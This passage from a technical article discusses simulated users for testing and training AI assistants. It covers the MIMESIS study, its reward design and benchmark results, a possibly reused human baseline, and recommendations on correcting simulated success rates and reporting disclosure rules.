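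### Training on what users were thinking

Conversation logs don't show what users thought but didn't say. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) adds 2,155 conversations in which people explained why they sent each message and what they thought of the replies. After training on 21.2 million examples of ordinary user messages, the model learned from these conversations to write a private thought before each message.

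The reported thoughts are also useful evidence about hidden preferences. GPT-5.6 searched the conversations for difficult behaviour and sorted it into 13 types. The most common, with 285 cases, was judging an answer by a standard the user hadn't stated. Users also added requirements after the assistant had made progress, and declined to answer its questions or answered them only in part.

Phan and colleagues then trained the model to show these behaviours in customer-service conversations. A judge model gave each conversation the reward

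(2e + 1.5p + n + 0.5c) / 5

where e measures how well the user showed the assigned behaviour, p its timing, n naturalness, and c consistency with the facts of the task. Consistency makes up only 10% of the reward, so a simulated user could do well while getting a fact wrong. Two thirds of these training conversations also called for a difficult behaviour, which is probably more than most customer-service conversations contain. The model may have learned to be difficult too often, although training on other tasks may have counteracted this.

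In *RealUserSim*'s comparison, the 9-billion-parameter version of *MIMESIS* scored 91.3 for how users share information, and Claude Opus 5 scored 69.5. The paper also reports that, with GPT-5.5 as the assistant, success rates on τ-bench were between 82.4% and 84.4% when three leading models played the customer, compared with 63.6% when people did. With each of the models trained to simulate users, the success rate was within 10.3 points of the human figure.

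The human figure of 63.6% needs checking because it is identical to the one Zhou and colleagues measured with an older assistant, GPT-5.2. If Phan and colleagues reused it, the higher success rates could partly reflect a better assistant, and the models that came closest to the human figure might not be the most realistic.

Assistants trained with *MIMESIS* as the user did better than those trained with GPT-5.5 when tested with each of nine other simulated users, averaging 29.5 against 26.1. The advantage therefore isn't limited to the simulated user they trained with, but the test didn't include real people.

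Reproducing *MIMESIS* takes a lot of computing power. The first stage alone took 32 graphics processors almost five days, and the last stage also needed a commercial model as the judge.

### Choosing a repair for the purpose

Whatever the simulated user is for, it helps to measure its disclosure before changing it. A few dozen scripted conversations with people and with the simulated user will show whether it volunteers too much, misses broad questions or stays silent when it should react. A checker helps if the simulated user volunteers too much. If it misses broad questions because it matches them too literally, broadening the definition of a matching question works better.

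To rank assistants, a developer usually needs only a written disclosure rule and a checker, because an error that affects every assistant equally will often leave their order unchanged. Personality instructions add risk with little benefit, since models exaggerate them differently. The developer should compare the assistants' missed disclosure rates, then repeat the test with a second simulated user that follows a different rule. For example, one could reveal a preference only when asked about its topic, while the other also volunteers a fifth of its preferences. If two assistants swap ranks between the tests, the developer can't tell from simulated users which is better and should have people test those two.

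None of the repairs makes a simulated success rate trustworthy by itself. Zhou and colleagues suggest having people do a smaller set of tasks that covers each domain and a range of difficulty. The developer can then use the results to correct the simulated rate. Suppose an assistant succeeds in 75% of all simulated tasks. On the 100 tasks that people also did, it succeeds in 76% with the simulated user and 62% with people. Subtracting this 14-point difference from 75% gives an estimate of 61% for the whole test. With 100 human conversations, the human rate alone is uncertain by about 10 points either way. The correction also may not apply to a different assistant.

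**Training an assistant.** A simple disclosure rule is a reasonable start, since an assistant trained with a simple simulated user also helped real people in the image study. Varying the simulated users matters more in training than in ranking assistants, because an assistant can learn the habits of a single simulated user. Training with several disclosure rules makes that less likely, and so may using a model trained on real users. The developer should keep at least one simulated user out of training, then test the final assistant with people. Gates need particular care because the assistant will learn whatever opens them, and under the rules above it would learn never to give a plain "I see".

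For any of these purposes, a developer who uses human conversations to improve a simulated user should keep others aside for evaluating it.

### What to report

Readers of a test with simulated users need four things to judge its scores:

- **The disclosure rule.** This includes the full prompt, an example card, the model and its settings, any checker, and what the user says when a question matches nothing.
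- **Measured disclosure rates.** The most useful are the share volunteered, the premature and missed disclosure rates, and the cumulative share by turn, given separately for each assistant and next to human figures where they exist.
- **Results under a second simulated user.** It should use a different model or a different rule, and the report should give both the scores and the ranking, since either can change without the other.
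- **A human check on some of the tasks.** The report should say who took part, how the tasks were chosen, whether people had a card or needs of their own, and whether the ranking and main conclusions stayed the same.
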